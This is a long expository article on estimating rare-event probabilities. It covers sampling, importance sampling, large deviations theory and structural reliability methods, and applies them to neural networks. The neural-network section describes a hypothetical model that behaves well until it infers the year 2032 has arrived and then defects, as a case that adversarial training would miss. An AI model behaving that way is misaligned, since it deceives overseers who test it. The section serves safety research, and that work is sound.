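# Rare-event estimation in physics and engineering without microscopic understanding, and what it teaches about neural networks

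## The task of estimating a probability too small to observe

Rare-event estimation is the part of applied probability that deals with tail probabilities, the probabilities of events too rare to expect in any practical number of trials. Structural engineers use it to estimate how likely a building is to collapse in an earthquake. Physicists use it for changes such as the freezing of a supercooled liquid, which may take far longer to begin than a computer can simulate. Some researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have since used it to estimate how often a neural network would produce a particular harmful output. Physicists and engineers often obtain such estimates without a detailed account of how the event comes about, but it is much less clear whether anyone can do the same for a neural network.

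The problem has one form in all these fields. Let X stand for everything uncertain about a case: the ground motion during an earthquake, the starting positions of the molecules, the text that a user types. X follows some stated distribution. The system turns X into an outcome, and a score function g turns the outcome into a single number that says how close the system has come to the event. The event occurs when the score reaches a threshold b, so the task is to find

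p = P(g(X) ≥ b).

*Rare Event Simulation* (Beck and Zuev, 2015) sets up the problem this way for buildings under earthquakes and aircraft in turbulence. X is the whole history of the shaking, and failure means that the score passes the threshold at any moment. A structure that can fail in several ways still needs only one score, the largest ratio of any response to its own limit, which exceeds 1 as soon as anything fails. Structural engineers call g a limit state function, and physicists call it an order parameter or a reaction coordinate.

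The probability p is an integral over the failing inputs, but as Zuev (2015) explains in *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation*, nobody can write down which inputs those are. The only way to learn whether an input fails is to run the system on it. Testing a grid of inputs is infeasible because the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of input variables, and reliability problems with a thousand variables are not unusual.

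### The cost of direct sampling

The obvious remedy is direct sampling: draw n inputs from their true distribution, run the system on each, and report the fraction that fail. Each run contributes a 1 with probability p and a 0 otherwise, which gives it a mean of p and a variance of p(1 − p). The average of n independent runs therefore has mean p, so the estimate is right on average, and variance p(1 − p)/n. The relative error, meaning the standard deviation of the estimate divided by the probability itself, is

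√(p(1 − p)/n) / p = √((1 − p)/(np)) ≈ 1/√(np).

The product np is the expected number of failures. A relative error of 10% therefore requires about a hundred failures, however rare they are, and so about 100/p runs. For p = 10⁻⁴, the example Zuev gives, that is a million runs. For p = 10⁻⁹, the lowest value in the range he reports from the reliability literature, it is 10¹¹ runs, which would take a single processor about three thousand years at one second per run.

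The formula also shows why people still use direct sampling. It doesn't include the number of input variables or the shape of the failing region, so the region can be however irregular without affecting the accuracy. Even when direct sampling takes too much computation for routine work, engineers use it to check more sophisticated methods on easier cases.

If a failure has probability p, *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) points out that with fewer than 1/p runs, the observed fraction of failures is almost always zero, so it can't be used to distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) adds that when p is below 1/n, direct sampling with n runs does worse than guessing zero. (An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is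 a simple kind of neural network.) Guessing zero has a squared error of p², while sampling has an expected squared error of about p/n, which is larger. On the rare occasion that a failure does turn up, the estimate jumps to 1/n, which is far above p.

Squared error is a poor measure of accuracy for probabilities this small. If the true probability is 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and the estimate is 10⁻¹⁰, the squared error is negligible even though the estimate is too high by ninety orders of magnitude. Accuracy is better measured by the ratio of the estimate to the true probability.

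### What the estimator has to know

Any method that beats direct sampling has to use knowledge of the problem, which can be of three kinds. The first is the probability distribution of the inputs X. The second is what the system does with a given X, which we can learn by running it. The third is why the system fails, meaning which inputs cause the failure and how they cause it.

A physicist simulating a liquid usually knows the forces between the molecules, because they are written into the program, and can work out the probability of any arrangement at thermal equilibrium from its energy. But the physicist doesn't know the route from liquid to crystal. Somewhere between the two are arrangements that are about equally likely to crystallize or return to liquid, and knowing the force law isn't enough to tell what they look like.

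An engineer often starts with less knowledge, since nobody derives the strength of a girder from its atoms. According to Zuev, the distributions of strengths and loads come from test data, expert opinion or the literature, and the "system" is usually a finite-element program, which divides the structure into small pieces and solves for their motion numerically. Beck and Zuev distinguish two ways such a program can be wrong. Its parameters may have the wrong values, which an analyst can handle by treating them as further random inputs and adding them to X. Or the real structure may behave in ways the program leaves out, which no distribution over the parameters can correct.

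A neural network is a series of layers, each of which multiplies its input by fixed coefficients, called weights, and then applies a simple nonlinear function. As in the physicist's case, anyone who has the weights has the complete microscopic law, and can run the network as often as computing resources allow. But an automatic training procedure set the weights and nobody designed the parts, so we mostly lack an explanation of why the network behaves as it does. Researchers can specify an input distribution and work with that, but the distribution of what users will actually type is available only through examples.

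### Errors of variance and errors of bias

How much the missing account of failure matters depends on where the method puts it to use.

In importance sampling, the analyst draws n inputs from a density q under which failures are common, rather than from their true density f, runs the real system on each, and gives each failure x the weight f(x)/q(x). If q makes an input a thousand times more likely than f does, a failure there gets a weight of one thousandth. The estimate is the sum of the failures' weights divided by n. Its expected value is exactly p for any q that gives nonzero density to every possible failure. The analyst's ideas about how the system fails go into the choice of q, so they affect only the estimate's variance. Beck and Zuev show that the best q is the true distribution restricted to the failures. Every weight then equals p and a single draw gives the exact answer, but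 writing that density down requires knowing p, so in practice analysts have to guess at it.

Variance can make an estimate badly misleading even when the method is unbiased. Suppose a system fails by a familiar route with probability 10⁻⁹ and by an unsuspected one with probability 9 × 10⁻⁹. An analyst chooses a sampling distribution q that lands on the unsuspected route once in a million draws and on the familiar one the rest of the time, with constant importance weights within each route, and takes a thousand draws. In about 999 of 1,000 such experiments, the estimate is near 10⁻⁹, a tenth of the true value, with so little scatter that the analyst has no reason to suspect a problem. In the remaining one, it is about 900 times too high. The average over all possible experiments is exactly right, but any single experiment gives a badly wrong estimate. More computing fixes this, because several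 million draws will almost certainly include the second route.

An analyst can also replace the system with a simpler model and calculate the probability from that. Zuev lists families of such methods in engineering, including Taylor expansions of the score function, response surfaces and other fitted approximations. With these methods, poor understanding of the system biases the estimate, and no amount of computing on the simpler model removes the bias. For example, a score that follows a bell curve exceeds its mean by six standard deviations with probability 10⁻⁹, while a score with the same mean and standard deviation but exponential tails on both sides does so with probability 10⁻⁴. Yet the two distributions put almost the same share of draws within two standard deviations of the mean, 95% and 94%. An analyst who fits a bell curve to the second will underestimate the probability by a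 factor of a hundred thousand, and further samples will only make the mean and standard deviation of the wrong curve more precise.

An analyst who distrusts a simple model can use it to choose q and then run the real system on the draws, so that the model's mistakes add variance to the estimate rather than bias. This method requires the real system to fail in some of the runs, which an estimate from the simple model alone doesn't need.

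A finite-element program only approximates a structure of steel and concrete, so even perfect sampling of the program leaves the program's own bias in the estimate. Neural network researchers avoid this problem because the program they run is the system they want to study. However, the input distribution they specify still only approximates real use, and reweighting samples does not correct for the difference.

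### Low-probability estimation for neural networks

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary as a candidate to come next. The surrounding software then picks the token with the highest logit or draws one at random, favouring those with higher logits. The numbers the network computes between input and output are its activations.

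Wu and Hilton define low-probability estimation as estimating the probability that a model's output has a given yes-or-no property when inputs are drawn from a given distribution, even when that probability is too small for direct sampling. In their experiments on small language models, the property is that one chosen token gets the highest logit. This fits the general form above, where the score is the token's logit minus the highest logit among the other tokens, and the threshold is zero. The property can be much more complex. In one of their examples, it is that the model writes buggy code, where "buggy" means that a second language model, asked whether the code contains bugs, ends its answer with yes.

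Both worked on this at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that aims to align future machine-learning systems with human interests. ARC is interested in the problem because training rewards good behaviour on average over the training examples. A fault that occurs on one in a billion inputs will probably never appear in training, but should appear about ten times in ten billion uses. The inputs may also change after release, and some users will deliberately search for ones that cause harm.

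The usual defence is adversarial training, in which a team searches for inputs that make the model misbehave and trains the model on them. This does not address inputs the team cannot find. In *Low probability estimation*, Hilton imagines a model that behaves well unless it infers from its input that 2032 has arrived, in which case it does something entirely different. To find this behaviour by search, the team would have to forge newspaper articles from 2032 that the model accepts as genuine. With a good estimator, they would need only a distribution of forgeries, with details such as the president's name filled in at random, that has some small chance of producing one the model accepts. They could then pick or train models for which the estimated probability of misbehaviour is low.

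The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues that a rough estimate would be enough to distinguish a model that sometimes chooses to cause harm from one that could only cause it by accident, because the first will cause harm far more often. The essay also acknowledges that the scheme needs an automatic detector of catastrophic outputs, which ARC does not yet know how to build with the properties it wants.

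Estimating the probability of an output can be easy even when searching for an input that produces it is hopeless. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a cryptographic scrambling into 256 bits. Finding an input that yields a given hash is computationally infeasible, but estimating the probability of that hash is trivial, because one can treat the output as random and answer 2⁻²⁵⁶. This doesn't require following the scrambling step by step, but the estimate is only as good as the assumption that the output behaves randomly.

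Trained networks are not hash functions, and how much one would have to know about them to estimate such a small probability is an open question. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that reverse-engineers a network's computation, mostly seeks explanations that people can follow, and accepts partial ones. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* sets the goal of a full explanation in a formal language, perhaps as large and unreadable as the network itself, which an algorithm would use to compute an estimate. This goal is less demanding than interpretability's in that no human needs to understand the explanation, but much more demanding in that the explanation must be complete. With a similar approach, Wu and colleagues have so far beaten sampling on wide, untrained networks with random weights, and they leave trained networks as an open problem.

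Physics and engineering suggest that a few well-chosen facts might be enough to estimate the probability, which would be less demanding. In an example from the Alignment Research Center, an output counts as catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, each condition holds for one input in a million, and the three are independent. The probability of catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸, and about three million runs are enough for a rough estimate, whereas direct sampling would take around 10¹⁸. But if some common cause makes all three conditions hold together for one input in 10¹², the estimate is too low by a factor of a million, and three million runs would almost certainly look the same in both cases.

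## Large deviations theory, for systems of many weakly dependent parts

Large deviations theory extends the multiplication of independent probabilities, as in the example of the three conditions, to systems with many parts. It gives the probability that an average over the parts is far from its usual value. Examples of such averages are the energy per molecule of a gas and the fraction of heads in many coin tosses.

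### The large deviation principle

Let X₁, ..., Xₙ be the contributions of n parts, and let Mₙ be their average. If the parts are independent and share a distribution with mean μ, then Mₙ approaches μ as n grows, by the law of large numbers. The average satisfies a large deviation principle if the probability of any other value a shrinks exponentially with the number of parts:

P(Mₙ near a) ≈ exp(−n I(a)).

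The function I, called the rate function, is zero at the typical value μ and positive elsewhere. The larger I(a) is, the faster the probability goes to zero.

The sign ≈ has a weaker meaning here than usual. *The large deviation approach to statistical mechanics* (Touchette, 2009) defines the principle by requiring that −(1/n) ln P approach I(a) as n grows. This limit removes any factor that changes more slowly than an exponential in n, so the rate function would be the same if the probability were a thousand times larger, or smaller by a factor of √n.

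For a fair coin, we can find the rate function by counting. Every sequence of n tosses has probability 2⁻ⁿ, so the probability of a fraction a of heads is the number of sequences with that fraction, divided by 2ⁿ. Stirling's approximation for factorials then gives

I(a) = ln 2 + a ln a + (1 − a) ln(1 − a).

This is zero at a = ½ and rises to ln 2 at a = 1, where every toss is heads and the probability is exactly 2⁻ⁿ.

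### Cramér's theorem

Few systems allow such counting. In 1938 Harald Cramér proved that when the parts are independent and share a distribution, that distribution determines the rate function. The proof bounds the probability above and below by expressions with the same exponent. *The large and moderate deviations approach in geometric functional analysis* (Prochno, 2024) sets out the steps.

For the upper bound, take a value a above the mean and any positive number k. The average is at least a exactly when exp(k(X₁ + ... + Xₙ)) is at least exp(kna). By Markov's inequality, the probability that a positive quantity reaches a given level is at most its expected value divided by that level. Writing E for the expected value, we get

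P(Mₙ ≥ a) ≤ exp(−kna) E[exp(k(X₁ + ... + Xₙ))].

Because the parts are independent, the expected value on the right is a product of n identical factors E[exp(kX)], one for each part. The logarithm of one factor, λ(k) = ln E[exp(kX)], is the cumulant generating function of a part. In terms of λ, the bound is

P(Mₙ ≥ a) ≤ exp(−n[ka − λ(k)]).

This holds for every positive k, so we can choose the k that makes the bound smallest. The resulting exponent is

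I(a) = max over k of [ka − λ(k)],

which mathematicians call the Legendre transform of λ. The best k is the one at which the slope λ′(k) equals a. Since the bound holds for every n and not only in the limit, exp(−n I(a)) is never below the true probability.

It might still be far above it. To rule this out, the proof switches to a distribution under which the rare average is typical, and keeps track of how much the switch changes each probability. Exponential tilting multiplies the probability of each value x by exp(kx) and rescales the result so that the total is 1:

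q(x) = p(x) exp(kx − λ(k)).

Tilting shifts weight from small values to large ones. The mean of the tilted distribution is λ′(k), so the k that gave the best upper bound moves the mean from μ to a. For example, multiplying the weight of heads by nine turns a fair coin into one that lands heads 90% of the time, which makes 90% heads typical.

A sequence with average m has a true probability equal to its tilted probability times exp(−n[km − λ(k)]). The compact proof in *The concentration game* (2026) then considers only the sequences whose average is within a small distance ε of a, for which the exponential factor is at least exp(−n[I(a) + kε]). Again by the law of large numbers, almost every long sequence drawn from the tilted distribution is in this group. The group's true probability is therefore at least about exp(−n[I(a) + kε]), and since ε can be as small as we like, the exponent I(a)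 is exact.

The same calculation shows that I(a) is the relative entropy between the tilted distribution and the original one. Relative entropy is a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. People who simulate physical systems also use tilting to draw samples in which a rare event is common.

### Ninety heads in a hundred tosses

We can test the theory's accuracy at a realistic size on the probability of at least 90 heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin. Here λ(k) = ln((1 + eᵏ)/2), the best k is ln 9, and I(0.9) = 0.9 ln 9 − ln 5, or about 0.368.

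| Method | Probability | Ratio to exact value |
|---|---|---|
| Exact sum | 1.53 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 1 |
| Exponent alone, exp(−100 × 0.368) | 1.04 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 6.8 |
| Exponent with prefactor | 1.55 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 1.01 |
| Bell curve with continuity correction | 1.39 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 91 |

The estimate from the exponent alone is about seven times too high, because it leaves out the slowly varying factors. These are easy to restore for coins. The probability of exactly 90 heads is the exponential divided by √(2π × 100 × 0.9 × 0.1), which is about 7.5. Each further head is about a ninth as likely as the one before, so including 91, 92 and more heads multiplies the result by about 9/8. The answer is then within about 1% of the exact value. Prochno notes that research on "sharp" large deviations supplies such prefactors for other systems.

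The bell curve in the last row has a mean of 50 heads and a standard deviation of 5, the correct values for 100 tosses. The continuity correction starts the tail at 89.5 rather than 90 because the number of heads is always whole. For at least 60 heads, the curve gives 2.87%, close to the true probability of 2.84%, but for at least 90, its estimate is 91 times the true probability.

Fitting a bell curve replaces the rate function with the parabola (a − μ)²/(2σ²), where σ is the standard deviation of one part. The two agree near the mean, and Touchette shows that this agreement is the central limit theorem in another form. At a = 0.9, the parabola gives 0.320 instead of 0.368. This difference is multiplied by the number of tosses in the exponent, so for 900 heads in 1,000 tosses, the bell curve overestimates the probability by more than twenty orders of magnitude.

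A bell-curve estimate can also be far too low. Suppose we replace the tosses with 100 other independent quantities that have the same mean (0.5) and standard deviation (0.5) but a different distribution.

| Distribution of each part | P(average ≥ 0.6) | I(0.9) | P(average ≥ 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss, 0 or 1 | 2.8% | 0.368 | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| Bell curve | 2.3% | 0.320 | 6.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| Exponential | 2.8% | 0.212 | 2.9 × 10⁻¹¹ |

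The mean and variance of the parts almost determine the probability near the centre, but the whole distribution of each part matters far out in the tail, where the probabilities differ by a factor of about two million.

Because the parts are independent, we can use Cramér's theorem to estimate the probability of a rare total without working out how a hundred parts combine to produce it. We still need to know how an individual part behaves, but that is usually easy to observe. In the coin example, the probability of at least 90 heads is about 10⁻¹⁷, but each toss lands heads half the time, and 2,500 tosses are enough to measure the probability of heads with a standard error of one percentage point. The accuracy of this measurement matters, because at least 90 heads would be about five times as likely if the true probability of heads were 51% rather than 50%.

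### Parts that depend on each other

Real parts usually influence each other. Jürgen Gärtner and Richard Ellis extended Cramér's theorem to many such cases by defining λ for the whole system rather than for one part:

λ(k) = limit of (1/n) ln E[exp(nkMₙ)] as n grows.

If this limit exists and is differentiable for every k, then Mₙ satisfies a large deviation principle whose rate function is again the Legendre transform of λ. This is the Gärtner–Ellis theorem, in the simplified form that Touchette gives. When the parts are independent, the formula reduces to Cramér's. Mathematicians have since proved large deviation theorems for neural networks with random weights.

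One of Touchette's examples is a coin whose tosses each depend on the one before. Suppose each toss repeats the previous result with probability ¾. Half of all tosses still come up heads in the long run. To find λ(k), we take the 2 × 2 table of probabilities for going from one result to the next, multiply the entries that lead to heads by eᵏ, and take the logarithm of the table's largest eigenvalue. The rate at 90% heads falls from 0.368 for independent tosses to 0.132. For 100 tosses, the exponent alone gives a probability of about 2 × 10⁻⁶ instead of 10⁻¹⁶.

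The theory still holds under dependence this mild, but the answer changes by ten orders of magnitude. The overall share of heads matches a fair coin's in both cases, so estimating the probability also requires some information about how the parts depend on each other, although λ condenses all of it into a single function of k.

### From a fine description to a coarse one

We may know the rate function for a detailed description of a system but want the one for a summary. The contraction principle connects the two. If the summary B is a continuous function h of the detailed description A, then

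I_B(b) = min of I_A(a) over all a with h(a) = b.

The probability of b is the sum of the contributions from every a that produces it. Each contribution is exponentially small in n, so the largest one dominates the sum.

For many rolls of a fair die, the detailed description is the share of rolls that land on each of the six faces, and the summary is the average roll, normally close to 3.5. By Sanov's theorem, the rate function for the shares f₁, ..., f₆ is their relative entropy from the fair die, the sum of fⱼ ln(6fⱼ). An average of 5 could come from rolling only fives, at a rate of 1.79, or from half fours and half sixes, at a rate of 1.10. The lowest rate among all mixes that average 5 is 0.424, for a mix of 48% sixes, 25% fives, 14% fours, 7% threes, 4% twos and 2% ones. This mix is the fair die's distribution, exponentially tilted until its mean is 5.

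Every sequence of rolls is equally likely. One mix is the most probable for a given average because vastly more sequences have it than have any other mix with that average.

### The least improbable route

If the average of many rolls is 5, the rolls almost certainly show roughly this mix. More generally, wherever a large deviation principle applies, when a rare event happens, it nearly always does so in the most probable way available, because all the others are exponentially rarer. *A basic introduction to large deviations* (Touchette, 2011) describes this as "the most probable of all improbable fluctuations". Structural engineers use the same idea when they look for the design point, the most probable combination of inputs that causes failure. Rare events also tend to barely reach the threshold that defines them. When 100 tosses give at least 90 heads, the number of heads is exactly 90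 in 89% of cases.

This greatly reduces the information needed for an estimate, since the most likely route alone determines the exponent. But an analyst who has found one route may have missed a likelier one, so the route found gives only a lower bound on the probability.

In the 1970s Mark Freidlin and Alexander Wentzell worked out the theory for systems that move under a steady force and weak random noise. If x is the state of the system, b(x) the force and ε the strength of the noise, the equation of motion is

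dx/dt = b(x) + √ε × noise.

Without noise, the system would follow the force exactly. Touchette gives the probability that it stays close to some other path as

P(path) ≈ exp(−J/ε), where J = ½ ∫ (dx/dt − b(x))² dt.

J is the rate function for whole paths, and 1/ε takes the place of n, the number of parts. J adds up a path's departures from the motion the force alone would produce, so it is zero only for the path without noise. By the contraction principle, the probability of reaching a distant state depends on the path to it with the smallest J.

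Suppose the force pulls the system back towards zero in proportion to its distance, b(x) = −γx. The best path out to a distance x is then the path the system would take back from x, run in reverse. Its J is γx², so the long-run probability of finding the system near x is about exp(−γx²/ε).

The same calculation gives the average time a system takes to escape from a stable state. If J* is the smallest J of any path out of the surrounding region, this time is about exp(J*/ε), so halving the noise roughly squares it. Freidlin and Wentzell proved this formula for a region with one stable point, to which the force returns the system from anywhere on the boundary. Touchette reports that Dykman, Luchinsky, McClintock and their collaborators have observed such optimal paths in analogue electronic circuits. Calculating the paths requires knowing the force everywhere along the way, but it doesn't require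 having seen an escape.

### Entropy and free energy

Touchette argues that physicists had been using large deviations theory for a century without calling it that, because entropy is a rate function with its sign reversed. Take n particles that each have K possible states, and suppose that all arrangements of the particles are equally likely. The entropy per particle s(u) is the logarithm of the number of arrangements with energy u per particle, divided by n, for large n. Dividing the number of arrangements with that energy by the total number Kⁿ gives

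P(energy per particle near u) ≈ exp(−n[ln K − s(u)]).

The rate function is a constant minus the entropy, so the most probable energy is the one with the highest entropy. Similarly, getting exactly 90 heads in 100 tosses of the coin is rare because only 1.7 × 10¹³ of the 1.3 × 10³⁰ possible sequences have that many.

Free energy corresponds to λ. When a system exchanges energy with surroundings at a fixed temperature, physicists weight each arrangement by exp(−βE), where E is its total energy and β is the inverse temperature in suitable units. This is exponential tilting with k = −β. The sum of these weights is the partition function Z, and −(1/n) ln Z is a form of the free energy per particle. Apart from a constant, it equals −λ(−β). The Legendre transform that turns λ into a rate function is therefore the same one that turns free energy into entropy in thermodynamics.

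Physicists can also measure entropy in the laboratory. They heat a body slowly, divide each small portion of heat it absorbs by the body's temperature at that point, and add up the results. This gives them the rate function for the energy, up to a constant, without tracking individual molecules.

### When one part does all the work

Cramér's theorem requires E[exp(kX)] to be finite. For distributions with heavy tails, where very large values are not rare enough, it is infinite for every positive k. Prochno treats parts that exceed a large value t with a probability of about exp(−c tʳ), where c is a positive constant and r lies between 0 and 1. The average of n such parts satisfies

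P(Mₙ ≥ a) ≈ exp(−c (a − μ)ʳ nʳ).

The exponent now grows as nʳ rather than n. With r = ½, going from 100 parts to 10,000 multiplies the exponent by 10 instead of 100, so a large system is much less safe than Cramér's theorem would imply.

The formula follows from a change in how the excess is most likely to arise. If all the parts share the excess, each must be somewhat larger than usual, and the exponent grows in proportion to n. But one part can supply the whole excess n(a − μ), with an exponent of only c[n(a − μ)]ʳ, while the rest take typical values. For large n, this is far more likely. *A subexponential version of Cramer's theorem* (2022) proves its lower bound in the same way, by separating one large term and applying the law of large numbers to the rest.

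The theory works even less well for power laws. Suppose the probability density of each part falls off as 1/x⁴ in both directions. The variance is finite, so the central limit theorem holds and a bell curve correctly describes ordinary fluctuations. But the rate function is zero everywhere, as Touchette points out for distributions of this kind. The probability that a single part is large enough to produce the deviation falls only as 1/n², which is slower than any exponential, so the theory gives no useful estimate of it.

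This is hard to detect from a sample, because the average of exp(kX) over any finite sample is finite even when the true expected value is infinite. An analyst who puts the sample average into Cramér's formula will get a rate function that looks ordinary.

### When the parts share a cause

Strong dependence breaks the theory in a different way. In an example that Touchette takes from Ioffe, a single fair coin toss adds either 1 or −1 to the average of n independent bell-curve variables with mean 0 and variance 1. The total is almost always near 1 or near −1. It is near 0 only if the average cancels the coin's contribution, and the probability of that is about exp(−n/2).

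The Gärtner–Ellis formula does not capture this. Here λ(k) = k²/2 + |k| has a kink at k = 0, so it violates the theorem's differentiability condition. Its Legendre transform is zero everywhere between −1 and 1, while the true rate function has a hump there and equals ½ at 0, so the formula misses the exponential decay at 0. When the formula is wrong in this way, it always overestimates the event's probability, because the Legendre transform of λ never exceeds the true rate function.

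Werner and Hartmann (2024), in *Numerical Estimation of Limiting Large-Deviation Rate Functions*, encountered this problem when they simulated random networks of points and links to estimate the rate function for the size of the largest connected group of points. When the networks are highly connected, the true rate function has a hump. In that case, the typical network changed abruptly as they varied the tilting, and their estimates differed systematically from the known function.

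They also tested a simpler system, in which the chance of rain on each day depended on the length of the period. The most likely fraction of rainy days was about 0.76 in the shortest periods and fell towards 0.25 as the periods got longer. A rate function measured at one length would have been wrong for longer periods, so they simulated several lengths and extrapolated.

An analyst who treats parts as independent and overlooks a rare common cause can dangerously underestimate the probability of an extreme event. Suppose one batch of coins in a million is defective and its coins land heads 90% of the time, while all other coins are fair. If we choose a batch at random and toss a hundred of its coins, the probability of at least 90 heads is about 6 × 10⁻⁷, some forty billion times the exact probability for independent fair coins. Yet the overall frequency of heads is almost exactly one half,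 and the correlation between any two coins from the same batch is less than one in a million.

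## Structural reliability analysis, for failure near a most probable point

Whether a bridge stands depends on a few dissimilar quantities, such as the strength of its steel and the weight of the heaviest traffic on it. Cramér's theorem does not apply here, because it requires a sum of many similar terms. Structural engineers still start from the most probable way to fail, called the design point, and estimate the probability of failure from the shape of the failure region around it.

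### From a structure to a limit state function

Engineers describe failure with a limit state function g of the random inputs, which is positive while the structure is safe and zero or negative when it fails. (The scores in the earlier sections instead rose towards the event.) The simplest example is g = R − S, where the resistance R is the largest load a member can carry and S is the largest load it will meet. For a real girder, an engineer chooses one way it could fail, such as bending at midspan, and uses a finite-element program to compute the force there for given loads. The engineer treats inputs that hardly vary, such as the girder's length, as fixed.

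Suppose that R has mean 200 and standard deviation 20, that S has mean 100 and standard deviation 15, and that both are normal and independent. Then g is normal with mean 100 and standard deviation √(20² + 15²) = 25. Failure requires g to fall four standard deviations below its mean, so

p = Φ(−4) = 3.2 × 10⁻⁵,

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, is below x.

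Early reliability indices generalised this calculation by dividing the mean of g by its standard deviation. The result depends on how the engineer writes g. The function R/S − 1 is negative in the same cases as R − S, but if we approximate it by a straight line around the mean values, the index is 2.8 instead of 4, and the estimated failure probability is almost 90 times larger. In 1974 Hasofer and Lind proposed an index that depends only on the boundary between safe and failing inputs, so rewriting g without moving that boundary doesn't change the index. This was an important reason why engineers adopted it, according to Breitung (2017), in *The Geometry of Limit State Function Graphs and Subset Simulation*.

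### The nearest failure point

The method first converts every input to a standard normal variable. If an input x has cumulative distribution F, then u = Φ⁻¹(F(x)) is standard normal, because it maps each percentile of x to the same percentile of the standard normal distribution. For correlated inputs, Breitung recommends the Nataf transformation, which also uses the correlations between pairs of inputs.

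In the new coordinates, the probability density is proportional to exp(−|u|²/2), where |u| is the distance from the origin. Density falls with distance in the same way in every direction, so the most probable failure point is the one nearest the origin. Its distance |u| is the Hasofer–Lind index β.

In the example, R = 200 + 20u₁ and S = 100 + 15u₂, so g = 100 + 20u₁ − 15u₂ and the boundary g = 0 is a straight line. Its nearest point to the origin is (−3.2, 2.4), at a distance of 4, where the resistance and the load are both 136. The most likely failure therefore combines a rather weak member with a rather heavy load.

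When the boundary is curved, engineers find the design point by iteration. At the current point u, they compute g and its gradient ∇g, the list of its slopes with respect to each input. They pretend that g is linear with those slopes, and move to the point nearest the origin where this linear function is zero:

u_new = [(∇g·u − g) / |∇g|²] ∇g.

They repeat this until the point stops moving. For a straight boundary, one step is enough.

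The first-order reliability method (FORM) then replaces the boundary with the plane that touches it at the design point. Since the distribution is the same in every direction, the probability of lying beyond a plane at distance β is Φ(−β) for any number of inputs. *Reliability analysis of high-dimensional models using low-rank tensor approximations* (2016) credits the method to Hasofer and Lind and to Rackwitz and Fiessler (1978).

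According to Chiron (2023), FORM needs fewer than a hundred evaluations of g, even for very small probabilities, if the gradient is available. Direct sampling would need about three million to estimate 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ with a relative error of 10%. But if the engineer has to obtain the gradient by changing one input at a time, the number of evaluations FORM needs grows with the number of inputs.

If the failing region is convex, it lies entirely beyond FORM's plane, so FORM's estimate Φ(−β) is an upper bound on the true probability, as *Error analysis for probabilities of rare events with approximate models* (2020) notes.

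### Curvature and the large deviation exponent

The second-order reliability method (SORM) also takes account of how the boundary bends. Turn the axes so that the design point lies at distance β along the first one. Nearby, the boundary is approximately

u₁ = β + ½(κ₂u₂² + ... + κₙuₙ²),

where each curvature κ is positive if the boundary bends away from the origin in that direction and negative if it bends towards it. For given values of the other inputs, u₁ now has to exceed β + δ, where δ is the half-sum on the right. When β is large and δ is small, Φ(−β − δ) is close to Φ(−β) exp(−βδ). Averaging this over the other inputs gives the correction that Breitung published in 1984:

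p ≈ Φ(−β) × 1/√(1 + βκ₂) × ... × 1/√(1 + βκₙ).

The correction does not include curvature along the first axis, because the density falls much faster in that direction than perpendicular to it. *Extreme event probability estimation using PDE-constrained optimization and large deviation theory* (2020) shows this in deriving a similar correction, which it applies to tsunamis.

For large β, Φ(−β) is approximately exp(−β²/2)/(β√(2π)). The exponential is the large deviation estimate, because ½|u|² is the rate function for standard normal inputs and β²/2 is its smallest value in the failure region. In the example, the exponential alone is exp(−8), or 3.4 × 10⁻⁴, which is about ten times too high. FORM supplies most of the missing prefactor, and SORM corrects it for curvature.

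*Computing Rare Probabilities of Voltage Collapse* (2026) arrives at the same formula using methods from physics. It looks for the most probable pattern of electricity demand at which a power grid no longer has a stable operating state. When demand is normally distributed, its first-order estimate is identical to FORM, with β = √(2I), where I is the rate function at that point. According to Schorlepp and Grafke (2025), in *Scalability of the second-order reliability method for stochastic differential equations*, mathematicians know SORM as sharp large deviation theory, and physicists know it as the instanton method with one-loop corrections.

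All three rest on mathematics that guarantees the relative error goes to zero as the failing region moves away from the origin, for a fixed number of inputs and a single well-behaved design point. It does not give the size of the error at β = 4.

### The tail sensitivity problem

Now give the load a Gumbel distribution with the same mean and standard deviation. Engineers often use this distribution for the largest of many values, such as the heaviest load in a year. Its cumulative distribution is

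F(s) = exp(−exp(−(s − m)/b)),

with mean m + 0.577b and standard deviation πb/√6. To match 100 and 15, we need b = 11.70 and m = 93.25.

For high loads, the probability that S exceeds s is close to exp(−(s − m)/b). Averaging this over the normally distributed resistance gives

p ≈ exp(−(200 − m)/b + 20²/(2b²)) = exp(−9.13 + 1.46) ≈ 4.7 × 10⁻⁴.

This is about 15 times the probability with a normal load, although the means and standard deviations have not changed.

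The design-point search also works well here. Starting from the origin, it reaches distances of 4.25, 3.38 and 3.34 in its first three steps and then barely moves. The boundary bends slightly towards the origin, so approximating it with a plane underestimates the probability. The curvature correction removes most of this error.

| Load distribution | R and S at design point | β | FORM | SORM | Exact |
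|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 136 | 4.00 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Gumbel | 169 | 3.34 | 4.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.7 × 10⁻⁴ |

The choice of load distribution matters far more here than the choice between FORM and SORM. It also changes the explanation of how the structure fails. When the load is normally distributed, most of the distance to the design point comes from low resistance, but with a Gumbel distribution most of it comes from high load.

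Failure probabilities depend strongly on the tails of the input distributions, where there are few or no data. This is called the tail sensitivity problem. Suppose that S is the largest load in a year and that the engineer has 50 years of records. The chance that the records contain no load above 136 is about 66% if the load is normal and about 27% if it is Gumbel, so the absence of such loads is only weak evidence for the normal distribution. The yearly probability of a load above 169, where the Gumbel design point lies, is two in a million under the normal distribution and 1.5 in a thousand under the Gumbel. Under either distribution, 50 years of records will usually contain no load that heavy.

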